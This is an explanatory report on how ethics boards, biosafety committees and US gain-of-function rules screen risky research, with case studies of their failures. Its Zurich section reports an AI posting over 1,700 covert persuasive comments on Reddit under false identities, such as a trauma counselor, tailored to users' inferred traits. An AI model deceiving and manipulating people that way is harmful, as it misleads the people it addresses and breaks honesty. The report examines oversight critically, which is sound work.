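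A group training a language model on people's writing often comes only a little closer to needing review. Posts on an open website are generally not "private information", because their authors can't expect them to stay private. Even when information is private and identifiable, the rule exempts some research that reuses it, for example if the researchers record it so that the people in it can't readily be identified, never contact those people and don't try to re-identify them.

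Testing the agent that automates AI research involves no human subjects if its developers run it only on computers. If they pay 40 programmers to work alongside it and record how they perform, the programmers are human subjects. The study might still be exempt as a "benign behavioral intervention", a category for brief, harmless tasks that adults agree to in advance. If it isn't exempt, the board will review the consent form, the programmers' privacy and any risks to them, but not whether the agent could later improve itself faster than people can check it.

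A project can therefore be "exempt" or "not human subjects research" and still be dangerous. Both labels describe how the project involves people, so a funder would be wrong to read either as a finding of safety.

### Flawed patches for Linux

In August 2020 Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, computer scientists at the University of Minnesota, tested whether an attacker could slip security holes into Linux, the free operating system that runs much of the internet. Volunteers and company engineers, called maintainers, review the changes that outsiders submit. Using false names, the researchers emailed maintainers a few small patches, each meant to fix a minor bug while making a more serious flaw possible. The researchers planned to reveal the flaw and supply a correct patch if a maintainer seemed ready to accept a flawed one, so that no hole would reach users.

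Wu and Lu did not ask the university's IRB before they started. In a note they published in December 2020, after other researchers had criticized them, they explained that they had not thought of the work as human research. By then they had consulted the IRB, which agreed and gave them a letter saying so. They argued that they were studying the process for checking patches and were not collecting personal information about the people who checked them.

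This is a possible reading, since the definition depends on whether information is "about" a person. But the maintainers were living people, the researchers interacted with them by email, and the result depended on whether they noticed a flaw. The researchers also deceived them and took up their time without consent. A board that counted the maintainers as subjects would have had to ask about consent. It might still have overlooked Linux users, the people most at risk if the precautions failed.

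The dispute escalated in April 2021, when another member of Lu's group submitted a batch of poor patches. The researchers said these came from an unrelated project, but Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, no longer trusted the group. He stopped accepting contributions from the university and proposed removing those it had already made. The university suspended the research, and Wu and Lu apologized and withdrew their paper, which a leading security conference had accepted.

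Linux developers then had to recheck 435 earlier contributions from people at the university. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board reported in May 2021 that the vast majority were sound and 39 needed fixing. It also found that maintainers had caught or ignored all the invalid patches from the 2020 experiment. The damage was mostly lost time and trust, which the IRB's letter did not prevent.

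### AI persuasion on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested whether AI could change people's minds on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with millions of members. People post an opinion, invite others to argue against it and give an award to any comment that changes their view. The researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments from accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary users. Some claimed a false identity, such as that of a rape survivor, a trauma counselor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, a second AI model first guessed the original poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts.

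According to the university, the ethics committee of its Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences considered a project in April 2024 made up of four studies, one of which would put AI agents in online forums. In a non-binding opinion, the committee warned that this study was exceptionally challenging. It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules.

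The researchers ran the experiment without telling the forum's users, although its rules banned undisclosed AI content. They argued that disclosure would have ruined the experiment and that a person had checked every comment before it was posted. They told the forum's moderators only afterwards. The moderators also learned that the team had switched from arguments based on general values to personalized ones without going back to the committee. In its instructions to the AI model, the team falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

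When the moderators complained, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. It declined to block publication, saying that the project had yielded important insights and that its risks were minimal. The Common Rule's second question similarly weighs the value of the knowledge against the risk to participants. The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, and Reddit's chief lawyer called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The researchers then decided not to publish. Their draft reported that the AI comments had changed people's views three to six times as often as human ones.

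Unlike the Minnesota board, the Zurich committee identified the main problem in advance, but it lacked the authority to insist. The US rule would probably have been stricter if it had applied. It exempts harmless behavioral experiments only if subjects agree beforehand to take part and, where researchers intend to deceive them, to be deceived. Without that agreement, the study would not have qualified for the exemption, and an IRB would have had to decide whether it could go ahead without consent.

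Even a strict board would have focused on the forum's users, with no duty to ask whether the study was developing a method of covert persuasion that others could copy. The university later said that the faculty's committee would review such studies more strictly and that researchers would have to coordinate with online communities before experimenting on them.

### How well boards protect subjects

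Both cases became known because the people affected complained. Complaints are one of the few ways to find out what IRBs miss, because nobody has measured how often they catch risks, even the ones they are supposed to find.

Abbott and Grady (2011), in *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs*, found 43 studies of American boards. The studies described how boards were organized, how long their reviews took and how much boards differed, but left it unclear how well they protected people. GAO cites this review and three later ones in reporting that there is still no validated measure of how well boards protect people.

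Disagreement between boards is easier to study, because researchers who work at many sites often have to send the same plan to many boards. Green, Lowery and colleagues (2006) did this with a low-risk study at 43 clinics for US veterans. Ten boards gave it a quick review, 31 required a full review, one exempted it and one refused it as too risky. At least some of these boards must have been wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. It is also weak evidence about dangerous studies, on which boards might agree more.

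*Ethics review, reflective equilibrium and reflexivity* (Morton, 2021) offers a possible explanation for why two ethics committees could conscientiously answer the same list of questions and still reach different decisions. Morton watched British committees discuss 17 applications and interviewed 12 of their members. The committees checked formal principles and paperwork, but they also relied on emotion, imagination and whether they trusted the researcher. Morton did not test whether intuition made the decisions better or worse.

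The closest thing to a test of how often IRBs catch risky studies is an undercover investigation that GAO ran from January 2008 to March 2009. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009), testimony to Congress, describes how investigators invented a medical device company, a researcher with a forged medical license, and a device to help women heal after surgery. The device matched several official examples of products that pose a significant risk. The investigators sent three real, independent IRBs a plan to test it on people.

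Two of the boards asked for so much evidence that the investigators gave up. One wanted results from the animal tests mentioned in the plan, but there were none. A member of the other called the plan the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The third board asked for a consent form written at a fifth-grade reading level, and then approved the trial unanimously. Its minutes described the device as "probably very safe". The investigators had told the board that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already cleared the device. Nobody checked the agency's public database, which had no record of it. None of the three boards questioned the forged license.

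The investigators also invented an IRB that had only a mailbox for an address. They registered it with HHS and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company sent it a plan to add a clinic to a trial involving invasive surgery. HHS then accepted the fake board as the overseer of the fake device company. Three HHS employees handled about 300 registrations and 300 such applications a month, and officials said they did not check whether the information was true.

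Two refusals from three boards can't be treated as a detection rate. GAO chose boards with relatively light paperwork, which may have been laxer than most, and it tested them with a fraudulent plan, which might not resemble one from honest but careless researchers. It also submitted no harmless plans, so we can't tell whether the two strict boards would have refused those too. The test does show that the same questions can lead to opposite decisions, depending on whether the board asks for evidence. The lenient board followed the formal steps of a review and even improved the consent form.

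ProPublica's *Reports Show Weaknesses in Oversight of Clinical Trials* identified the board that had approved the trial as Coast IRB, in Colorado. Coast admitted that its system had been more vulnerable than it thought. After the test, Coast agreed to stop reviewing new studies of FDA-regulated products, and it later closed. HHS also added a notice to its website saying that registering a board does not mean HHS has judged it competent.

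Inspections are still rare. GAO reported in 2023 that the HHS research protection office had inspected an average of seven boards a year since 2010, fewer than 1% of those it oversees. The FDA averaged 133 inspections a year and found serious violations in 4% of them. Inspectors check whether boards follow the regulations, but a board could follow them and still make a bad decision. The most common faults in the FDA's formal letters were poor minutes and missing written procedures.

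GAO recommended that HHS and the FDA work out how to measure whether boards protect people. One of its suggestions was to give boards mock proposals and see whether they spot the main ethical problems, an open and repeatable version of the 2009 test. The agencies have since formed a working group and consulted experts, but in May 2026 GAO still listed the recommendation as partially addressed, and its latest progress update dated from 2024. Arnold Ventures' *Institutional Review Board (IRB) Accountability and Oversight*, a philanthropy's policy brief that cites press reports from October 2025, asks Congress to make HHS develop such measures. The measures it proposes would cover trial quality and patient protection.

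## How do life-science funders question a risky experiment?

Biologists who want to alter the genes of a virus or a bacterium usually have to satisfy an institutional biosafety committee (IBC), whose job includes protecting people outside the study. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) requires an IBC at every institution that receives its money and works with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, meaning DNA or RNA that scientists have spliced together or built from scratch. The committee must have at least five members, including at least two with no other tie to the institution, to represent people who live nearby.

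### What a biosafety committee asks

NIH's guidelines list the committee's duties. Turned into questions, the main ones are:

1. Which organism will the researchers use, where do the new genes come from and what will they do?
2. What level of containment does the work need?
3. Do the laboratory's facilities, procedures and practices meet that level?
4. Do the staff have the training and expertise to do the work safely?

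The answer to the first question largely determines the answer to the second. The guidelines sort microbes into four risk groups, from those that do not make healthy adults ill to those that cause serious or lethal disease and usually have no vaccine or treatment. Containment also has four levels, from level 1, where staff can work on an open bench, to level 4, where they work in sealed suits or sealed cabinets. The committee starts from the organism's risk group, then raises or lowers the containment level if the planned changes would make the organism more or less dangerous.

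A trigger list determines how much review a project gets. Some experiments are exempt, and for others the researcher only has to notify the committee when work begins. Most genetic work on disease-causing microbes needs the committee's approval first. A few experiments, such as cloning the genes for extremely potent toxins, also need approval from NIH.

If the group with the protein-design model wanted to make some of the model's proteins in a harmless strain of bacteria, the committee would check whether any of the proteins might be toxic and whether the room and staff were suitable, but it would have no reason to ask who else could use the model.

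The committee's job continues after approval. According to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, institutions must report significant problems, violations and accidents within 30 days. At containment levels 3 and 4, they must immediately report any spill or accident that might have exposed someone. They must also post on a public website the minutes of IBC meetings held since June 2025.

Biosafety review is about keeping the organism contained. Whether someone could misuse the results is a separate question, because results are meant to be shared outside the laboratory. Researchers can do an experiment behind perfect containment and then publish a paper that others could use to repeat it without any. Better containment would satisfy the biosafety committee but would not reduce that risk. A microbe can also endanger the people who handle it even if the findings are of no use to an attacker.

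The current guidelines also leave out some ordinary biosafety risks. They apply to genetic engineering, so they don't require a laboratory that grows an unmodified dangerous microbe to consult its IBC, although many universities do. NIH published a draft replacement in August 2026. According to NIH's table of changes (2026), the new policy would also cover toxins, prions (misfolded proteins that can transmit disease) and natural microbes that cause human disease. Each institution would have to give NIH a written assurance of compliance, which NIH would approve for four years at a time. NIH's stated aim is to cover all biohazards while removing red tape for low-risk research (*Request for Comment*, 2026). The comment period ended on October 19, 2026.

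### Trigger lists from 2004 to 2025

In 2004 a committee of the US National Academies, chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink, proposed a way to review research that could be misused. It listed seven "experiments of concern" that experts should discuss before anyone carried them out. These would make a vaccine ineffective, make a microbe resistant to useful drugs, make it more virulent, help it spread, change the hosts it can infect, help it escape detection or turn it into a weapon. The committee wanted institutional biosafety committees (IBCs) to do the first review, since they already read proposals of this kind.

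The government first required such reviews across its agencies in 2012. Under that policy, an experiment counted as dual-use research of concern if it met three conditions. It had to involve one of 15 listed microbes and toxins, such as the Ebola virus or the bacterium that causes plague. It had to be likely to produce one of seven effects, similar to those on the 2004 list. And reviewers had to conclude that someone could directly misapply the results to cause widespread harm. The list of microbes made the policy easy to apply, because most biologists could see at once that they didn't work with anything on it. But the list also let officials overlook the same experiment on an unlisted microbe, and it contained no coronavirus.

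Federal agencies did the first round of reviews themselves. A companion policy in 2014 assigned the initial review to researchers and their institutions. Each institution had to set up a review committee or use an existing one, such as its institutional biosafety committee (IBC). NIH applied this policy to awards from January 2015 and gave institutions until that September to comply.

The 2017 framework was narrower. It covered pathogens that scientists make more transmissible or more virulent and that could then start a pandemic, but it did not list specific microbes. Reviewers had to judge whether the altered pathogen would probably spread widely among people and cause serious disease. If the funding agency thought it would, the agency sent the proposal to a panel in its parent department before funding it. The department could still approve the work if the benefits justified the risks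 and no safer method could answer the same question.

In May 2024 the government merged these rules. Category 1 of the new policy replaced dual-use research of concern, with a much longer list of microbes and toxins and nine outcomes instead of seven. Category 2 covered work on pathogens with pandemic potential, and this work still went to a department-level panel. According to COGR, an association of research universities, NIH planned to have the institute concerned decide after the reviews whether to fund a proposal in either category and write conditions into the award. The researchers would have to follow a plan for reducing the risks and report once a year for Category 1 and twice a year for Category 2.

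NIH (2025) planned to apply the 2024 policy from May 6, 2025. On May 5 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which called for a stricter policy within 120 days, according to the University of Minnesota's *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)*. The order led NIH to end or pause some projects while the government wrote the replacement.

### What the July 2026 policy prohibits

The replacement is dated July 20, 2026, more than ten months after the deadline in the order, and the White House released it on July 28. It bans federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research. The U.S. Government applies this label to work on a biological agent that aims at, produces or has a substantial risk of producing at least one of seven outcomes, if the work could also have significant negative consequences for society. Slightly reworded, the outcomes are:

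1. making the agent's effects more harmful;
2. disrupting a helpful immune response to the agent, or the effectiveness of a vaccine against it;
3. making the agent resistant to useful drugs or preventive measures, or helping it evade detection;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread deliberately;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
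7. creating or recreating an agent that has been eradicated or has died out.

These are almost the same seven effects as in the 2012 policy. The main change is that there is no longer a list of microbes. A biological agent is now any microbe, infectious material or biological toxin that can harm a living thing or damage food, water, equipment or natural resources. A footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms to the first outcome. Immune systems might fail to recognise these hypothetical microbes, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life.

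*New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes this as a move from a limited list of pathogens to the potential consequences of the research. The government still has a trigger list, but it now contains only outcomes.

The seven outcomes alone would cover a lot of ordinary biology. For example, researchers often adapt a human virus to infect mice so that they can test a vaccine, which changes the hosts the virus can infect. So the second half of the definition, about consequences for society, has to separate dangerous experiments from routine ones. The government's examples of these consequences include a surge of hospital admissions that overwhelms a health system and trade losses in an important farm product. The consequences can also include an information hazard, where knowledge alone may count as the harm, and an IBC has no comparable question.

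A separate category, potential dangerous gain-of-function research, covers work that "could potentially" lead to one of the outcomes and to serious consequences. Federal agencies may fund it after an independent review. The definitions imply a scale of likelihood. Work is outside the policy if experts think an outcome is technically possible but highly unlikely, needs review if they expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood", and is banned if the risk is substantial. The policy gives no numbers for these levels, so two careful reviewers could easily classify the same experiment differently. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who want tighter regulation worry about the vague wording.

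### Who decides, and when

The lead researcher makes the first assessment. Before applying for federal money for any life-science project, they must decide whether it meets either definition and confirm their answer in writing. They must consider biological, physical, technological, informational and "epistemic" risks, although the policy does not explain the last.

If the answer is "no", an official at the institution certifies that the application is accurate, and the funding agency checks the answer if it is considering funding the proposal. The proposal then goes through the ordinary process unless someone disagrees.

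If the answer is "maybe" or "yes", the researcher and the institution's review committee analyse the risks and benefits before they submit the proposal. The committee must have at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest. The government encourages institutions to include local residents and members of the institutional biosafety committee but does not require it. If the agency is interested in funding the proposal, the researcher and the committee write a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risks.

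Independent review begins only at this point. A single national body is to review potential dangerous gain-of-function research for all the agencies, normally within 90 days, and give the funding agency a recommendation. The body is "third-party" in that it is separate from the applicant and the agency officials handling the grant, but the funding agencies set it up and some of its members will be government officials. Members must declare that they have no conflicts of interest, and the body must publish their names and report each year on its recommendations.

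Waiting to review a proposal's risks until an agency is interested saves reviewers from studying proposals that would never win funding. But by the time an outsider asks about the danger, the researchers have put in months of work and an agency already likes the science.

Screening continues after the award. The institution's committee checks at least once a year that the researchers are following the plan. If the work turns out to fit the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, they must stop at once and tell the agency within 24 hours. This rule matters because biological experiments often produce unexpected results, including dangers that nobody could have identified at the application stage.

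### How the policy weighs benefits

Under the 2017 and 2024 rules, officials could fund an experiment they considered dangerous if they judged the knowledge worth the risk. In 2026 the government judged the whole class of such experiments in advance, concluding that the potential benefits do not outweigh the risks and that nobody should do this research "in any circumstance".

A footnote to the definition acknowledges that some research will help to develop vaccines, drugs and other countermeasures, and directs readers to weigh this benefit against the possible harm to society. Because the footnote is part of the definition, the benefit apparently helps to decide whether an experiment counts as dangerous gain-of-function research. Once reviewers have decided that it does, they can't use its benefits to justify approving it. The policy does not say how much benefit would offset a given harm,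 so the outcome may depend on whether reviewers consider the benefit before or after they classify the experiment.

The researcher and the institution consider benefits in their assessments of potential dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research. But the accompanying plan must change the experiment so that no banned research takes place, and the government specifies that the plan is not a way to allow "DGOF or potential DGOF research". This is hard to reconcile with another part of the policy, which permits potential DGOF research after review. The most likely reading is that researchers must redesign the work until the dangerous outcome is no longer a realistic prospect.

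Agency heads can ask for a faster review, completed within 30 days, if the potential benefits exceed the potential risks and the research either responds to a declared health or agricultural emergency or is critical to national security. The policy does not list this faster review as an exception to the ban.

### Research abroad

The policy also restricts international research, but on the basis of who does the work and where. Federal agencies may not fund any life-science research in a "country of concern", or research outside the United States by an institution or individual of concern. Four senior officials, including the secretary of state and the director of national intelligence, are to draw up the lists. Even a harmless study of soil bacteria would be ineligible for federal funding in a listed country.

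For research in another country, the agency has to judge whether the institution's safety and security oversight meets US standards. If the research could threaten public health or security and the country's oversight is inadequate, the agency can fund it only after assessing the threat and judging whether the institution itself can supervise the work properly.

### Penalties

An institution or researcher who breaks the rules can lose current federal funding immediately and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. The government may treat a researcher's violation as a violation by the employer, so a mistake in one laboratory could lead to penalties for the whole university.

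Researchers can lose their funding not only for lying but also for failing to recognise and report dangerous research that they did not anticipate. Each award must also state that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay. The term comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from someone who knowingly makes false statements to get federal money.

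Researchers who answer "yes" face months of review and may have to change the project or give it up. Those who wrongly answer "no" risk much more, and so do their colleagues. A cautious university will therefore want its staff to answer "yes" in doubtful cases, which would raise the false alarm rate, or to avoid doubtful research, which would leave no proposal to screen.

The ban covers only federally funded research, but institutions that receive federal money must also look for privately funded research that is dangerous or potentially dangerous and report it each year to their main federal funder. Institutions with no federal funding are only "strongly encouraged" to set up similar procedures, and are warned that not doing so may affect their chances of getting federal money later.

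### The missing guidance

The policy leaves a lot for the funding agencies to explain. It gave them 120 days to issue guidance on roles and review standards, until November 17, 2026, or November 25 if the count starts from the public release on July 28. Another passage allows 180 days for what seems to be the same guidance, which would put the deadline in mid-January 2027. The independent review body was due within 90 days, by October 18.

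No agency appears to have published final guidance by December 5, 2026, and the government does not appear to have announced the review body. The National Science Foundation has proposed funding rules that replace the term "Dual Use Research of Concern" with "Dangerous Gain of Function", according to FASEB's *Washington Update*, a newsletter from a federation of biology societies. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of changes to federal research rules, shows that the foundation has asked for a second round of comments on the draft.

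NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) explains that the suspension under the executive order will end only when both the guidance and the review mechanisms exist. Until then, NIH can't send projects it has flagged as potentially dangerous through the new process, even if reviewers would have approved them.

Universities have to interpret the policy for themselves. The University of Notre Dame's *Life Sciences Research* says that potential dangerous gain-of-function research will go to "a sponsor's own" independent review body, but the policy calls for a single government-wide body. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Federal policy updates for life sciences researchers* says the policy applies to work done entirely on computers. The duty to evaluate a project does apply to such work, but the ban mostly does not.

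### One proposal under two sets of rules

Suppose a university team studies a cattle virus that causes mild illness, does not infect people and is on no official list of dangerous agents. The team wants to understand why the virus does not infect pigs, and one planned experiment has a realistic chance of producing a version that can.

Under the 2024 rules, the IBC would review any genetic changes and set a containment level. The lead researcher would then compare the project with the two categories. Category 1 would not apply because the virus is not on the list, nor would Category 2, because nobody expects the virus to cause a human pandemic. The proposal would go forward without a dual-use review, and the agency could fund it.

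Under the 2026 policy, the IBC would do the same job, but the researcher's answer would probably change. The virus counts as a biological agent because it harms an animal, and infecting pigs would change its range of hosts. An outbreak on pig farms could cause the sort of trade losses that the government cites as an example of harm to society. So the researcher should report potential dangerous gain-of-function research, and the university's review committee would have to help analyse the risks before the team applied.

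If the agency liked the proposal, the team would have to redesign the risky experiment, perhaps by studying only a noninfectious part of the virus. The national review body would then take up to three months to make a recommendation. If its members thought the risk of producing the new version was substantial rather than non-trivial, the agency could not fund the original experiment.

If the proposal were changed so that the team aimed to make the virus infect pigs, and an outbreak could do serious damage, the 2026 policy would rule out federal money, however good the containment. The 2024 policy would still have let the proposal through because the virus was unlisted.

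If the team did the same experiment with a listed livestock virus, the 2024 policy would probably have placed it in Category 1. The university would have written a plan to reduce the risks, and the agency could have funded the work with conditions and annual reports. The 2026 policy would ban the experiment unless the reviewers accepted that its benefits, such as a vaccine for pigs, took it outside the definition. The 2026 policy also covers some experiments that the old list missed.

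### AI and computer-only biology

The 2026 ban leaves out most purely computational research. Instead, the White House science office is to convene a group from several agencies to monitor advances that combine biology and AI. The policy does not name the group's members, set a deadline for its first meeting, require it to publish anything, or give it the power to stop a project.

The policy's definition of life-science research includes bioinformatics, and institutions with federal funding must evaluate all their life-science projects. The group training a protein-design model would therefore have to consider the question, but could truthfully answer "no" because dangerous gain-of-function research is research "with a biological agent", and a model is not one. Like the label "not human subjects research", the answer would be correct but would give no information about what the model could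 do.

The 2024 policy did not require reviews of such work either, but it encouraged institutions to oversee computational research, whoever funded it, if it could produce models that help design dangerous agents.

There is a reasonable case for limiting review to laboratory work. A design on a computer can't infect anyone, and most computational biology is harmless, so reviewing all of it would produce many false alarms. Turning a dangerous design into a real organism would still require materials, equipment and skill. If federally funded US researchers planned to make one, the policy would cover their proposal at that point.

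The weakness of this argument is that someone other than the model's builders could make the agent. If the protein group puts its model online, someone in another country or a private laboratory can use it without applying for a US grant. If others could use a model to cause harm, the last useful time to ask about misuse is before its release, and the policy requires no check at that stage.

### Canada's licences

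Canada ties its rules to possession of the pathogen rather than to government money. Under the Human Pathogens and Toxins Act, which came fully into force in 2015, anyone who works with the pathogens and toxins it covers needs a licence from the Public Health Agency of Canada, with some exceptions. Applicants for a research licence must also submit a plan for managing biosafety and biosecurity risks, including dual use. A private company therefore has to meet the same requirements as a university with a federal grant, which closes a gap that the US government says it needs new legislation to close. But a licence can cover many projects, so institutions largely judge individual experiments themselves, and Canada has no equivalent of the US ban on funding seven kinds of outcome. The Canadian system also has the same gap for AI, because a group that only designs a pathogen on a computer doesn't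 possess anything that requires a licence.

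## What has dual-use screening caught, missed and wrongly stopped?

The 2026 US policy is too new to have produced results, so most of the evidence on dual-use screening comes from the rules it replaced. The 2017 framework is the easiest of these to assess because it sent the riskiest proposals to a single panel at the US health department (HHS). That panel reviewed only four projects before the framework ended.

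### The four projects

The final count comes from *Research Reviews*, a page kept by ASPR, the HHS office that coordinated the panel. NIH referred all four projects after its peer reviewers had judged them good science.

Two of the projects the panel reviewed were about how bird flu viruses spread among mammals. NIH first funded them in 2013. In October 2014 the government paused funding for experiments that could make influenza and certain coronaviruses more dangerous, and NIH redirected the money to other research. NIH referred the projects to the panel in 2018. The panel accepted both, with changes to increase the benefits and reduce the risks, and concluded that no safer method would answer the same questions as well. NIH released the money in 2019.

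The panel rejected the riskiest parts of the other two projects, which NIH referred in 2019 and 2024. NIH funded the rest of the 2019 project but none of the 2024 one. HHS does not publish proposals it turns down, so outsiders can't judge whether the panel was right.

GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) gives a different account of the 2019 project. It reports that the panel found the proposal acceptable with extra safeguards, and that NIH funded it only after the researchers switched to methods that did not involve an enhanced pathogen. The two accounts agree that NIH did not fund the risky part but disagree about who stopped it. If GAO is right, the panel had not refused any project by September 2022, and NIH was more cautious than the panel. ASPR's account is more recent and comes from the office that ran the reviews, but GAO audited the process much closer to the time.

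According to ASPR, the panel turned down risky work in two of the four projects it reviewed, all of which NIH had already picked out as unusually dangerous. British ethics committees refuse about 5% of applications, but because of NIH's selection, the panel's higher rate doesn't show that it was strict.

Screening probably changed other proposals before they reached the panel. According to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), a committee at NIH's infectious disease institute decided which proposals needed department-level review. Researchers could then go ahead with the review, modify or remove the risky work, or submit a new proposal. Those who removed the work avoided the panel. NIH does not appear to have published how many did.

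### What GAO found in 2023

The panel could review only what a funding agency sent it. Agencies had to refer research that they "reasonably anticipated" would create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, but HHS had never explained how likely that outcome had to be. One expert told GAO that some people might read the phrase as "more likely than not" and others as "certain". An agency that waited for certainty would refer hardly anything, because researchers seldom know in advance what an experiment will produce.

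HHS officials admitted that the wording was open to interpretation. NIH officials said it was clear enough, although NIH's infectious disease institute had written its own guidance telling staff to include doubtful cases. By September 2022, every referral had come from that institute, one of 27 at NIH.

GAO could not tell whether the panel had the right expertise, because HHS did not disclose who was on it. The panel's chair said this protected members' privacy and safety, and HHS officials said some staff had received threats over their supposed involvement in gain-of-function research. GAO accepted the concern but thought HHS could describe the members' qualifications without naming them. HHS also did not explain how the panel applied its eight criteria, which included whether the benefits justified the risks and whether the work was ethically justifiable. Officials said publishing details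 could expose applicants' intellectual property.

The panel's advice was not binding, but GAO found that the award conditions for the two projects NIH funded after review matched the panel's recommendations. NIH seems to have taken the advice seriously once a proposal reached the panel, so the weak point was getting proposals referred to it.

GAO recommended that HHS define "reasonably anticipated" and publish more about the panel. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed with these recommendations, and it had not carried out either of them by December 2025.

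### The bird flu studies of 2011

Critics of dual-use screening usually argue from particular cases. The useful questions about each case are whether anyone asked if the work was dangerous before it began, whether they got the answer right, and who noticed if they didn't.

In late 2011 the public learned that two research teams had given the H5N1 bird flu virus the ability to spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use as a stand-in for people. HHS had helped pay for the research. Seven years earlier, the National Academies committee had included making microbes more transmissible in its list of "experiments of concern", but funders did not have to ask about it until 2012.

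The government's biosecurity advisers reviewed the H5N1 research only after the teams had written up their results. In December 2011 they asked the journals to leave out important details, and in March 2012, after seeing revised papers, they supported publication. The controversy led to a year-long moratorium on this kind of H5N1 research, according to The Scientist's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*.

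No one gave an official answer before the work began, so there is none to judge as right or wrong. Experts still disagree about what the answer should have been. According to some of the literature that GAO reviewed, the studies identified changes that might let the virus spread easily among people, which could help health officials watch for them. According to other sources, however, the research did not directly lead to any vaccine, drug or other way to prevent a pandemic.

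Asking the screening questions earlier might not have stopped the studies. The HHS panel knew about this dispute when it reviewed the two projects on bird flu transmission in 2018, and it still approved them.

### The EcoHealth grant

EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit based in New York, received nearly $8 million from NIH between May 2014 and July 2021, according to The Intercept (2023). It passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology for coronavirus research.

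NIH staff did ask about the danger in this case, but only after some of the work was done. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* is based on internal emails that the advocacy group, a critic of NIH's oversight, obtained through a lawsuit. In May 2016 EcoHealth sent NIH a progress report showing that its partners in Wuhan had already made two altered bat coronaviruses. It also proposed further experiments. The government's funding pause was in force, so on June 30 an NIH program officer asked more than a dozen colleagues whether they had concerns.

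Several replied that they had none. On July 7 NIH told EcoHealth that the pause did not apply, on condition that the researchers stop and report immediately if an altered virus grew much better than expected. One official kept asking whether anyone needed to approve the safety of the Wuhan laboratory. Her colleagues discussed the question but did not consult the federal program that regulates the most dangerous pathogens.

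NIH did not send the project to the HHS panel after 2017 either. Its officials told GAO that the bat viruses did not count as potential pandemic pathogens because they had not been shown to infect people. The officials also said that nobody expected the experiments to make the viruses more dangerous to people.

People still disagree about whether NIH applied the rules correctly. Peter Daszak, then EcoHealth's president, and Anthony Fauci, then head of NIH's infectious disease institute, told Congress that the pause did not cover the work. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and a longtime critic of such research, calls the work a clear violation.

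NIH's expectation that the altered viruses would not become more dangerous is easier to judge. EcoHealth's fifth-year report showed that one of them was far more infectious in mice than the original virus, at times exceeding NIH's limit. A result in mice does not prove that the virus would have been more dangerous to people. But NIH had set the limit to catch unexpected results like this, and EcoHealth did not stop the work and report the result immediately.

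NIH staff had noticed the first problem when they read a progress report. EcoHealth's later report revealed the second, and federal auditors then examined how NIH had supervised the grant. NIH and EcoHealth did not monitor the research effectively and so missed opportunities to oversee it, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023). HHS suspended the grant in 2024, and in 2025 it barred EcoHealth and Daszak from federal funding for at least five years.

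In the 2016 review, NIH staff relied heavily on the applicant's account of the risk, and then relied on the applicant to tell them if it turned out to be wrong. A better question might not have prevented this failure.

None of this shows where COVID-19 came from. The viruses in these experiments were too different genetically to have produced the pandemic virus, as U.S. Right to Know acknowledges, and nobody has proved whether the pandemic began in a laboratory or with animals. NIH's handling of the grant can be judged without knowing how the pandemic began.

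### The Boston University study

In October 2022, researchers at Boston University posted a study online in which they had combined two strains of the virus that causes COVID-19. The university said its biosafety committee had approved the work. It also said it had not needed to tell NIH beforehand, because it had paid for the experiments itself.

So someone had asked about containment, but the HHS panel did not review the study. By then the panel had reviewed only three projects, all on influenza. The Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates who may possess the most dangerous pathogens, did not cover the study either. According to GAO, an official at a research institution had voluntarily told the program in April 2021 about planned work that might make the COVID-19 virus more dangerous. In November 2021 the program responded by adding certain combinations of that virus with the original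 SARS virus to its list. The Boston researchers had combined two strains of the COVID-19 virus, so the new entry did not cover their work.

The government chose not to simply list the COVID-19 virus because hospitals and testing laboratories would then have had to report every sample in which they found it, and only registered laboratories could have worked on treatments. Officials could exempt people from these requirements for at most 60 days, but the pandemic had already lasted more than two years.

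It is unclear whether the HHS panel should have reviewed the study. The 2017 framework applied to pathogens that were likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent. GAO gives the COVID-19 virus as an example of a pandemic pathogen. But according to the Washington Examiner's *Advisers call for greater NIH oversight of pathogens including coronavirus*, in early 2023 the government's biosecurity advisers recommended widening the definition to include pathogens like it. This suggests they thought the existing wording might leave it out. They warned that the emphasis on the most extreme pathogens "could result in overlooking some research".

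The study drew public attention only after the researchers had posted their results. By then a refusal could no longer prevent an accident during the work or the spread of the findings.

### The projects paused in 2025

False alarms are easier to find than misses, because researchers complain when their work is stopped. After President Trump's executive order of May 2025, NIH reviewed its grants for dangerous gain-of-function research and by July had suspended more than 40 of them. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, counted at least 22 on tuberculosis. Its statement cites reports in *Science*, *Nature* and *The Washington Post*. *Science* also obtained a letter to the White House in which NIH's deputy director, Matthew Memoli, listed another 172 awards for possible suspension.

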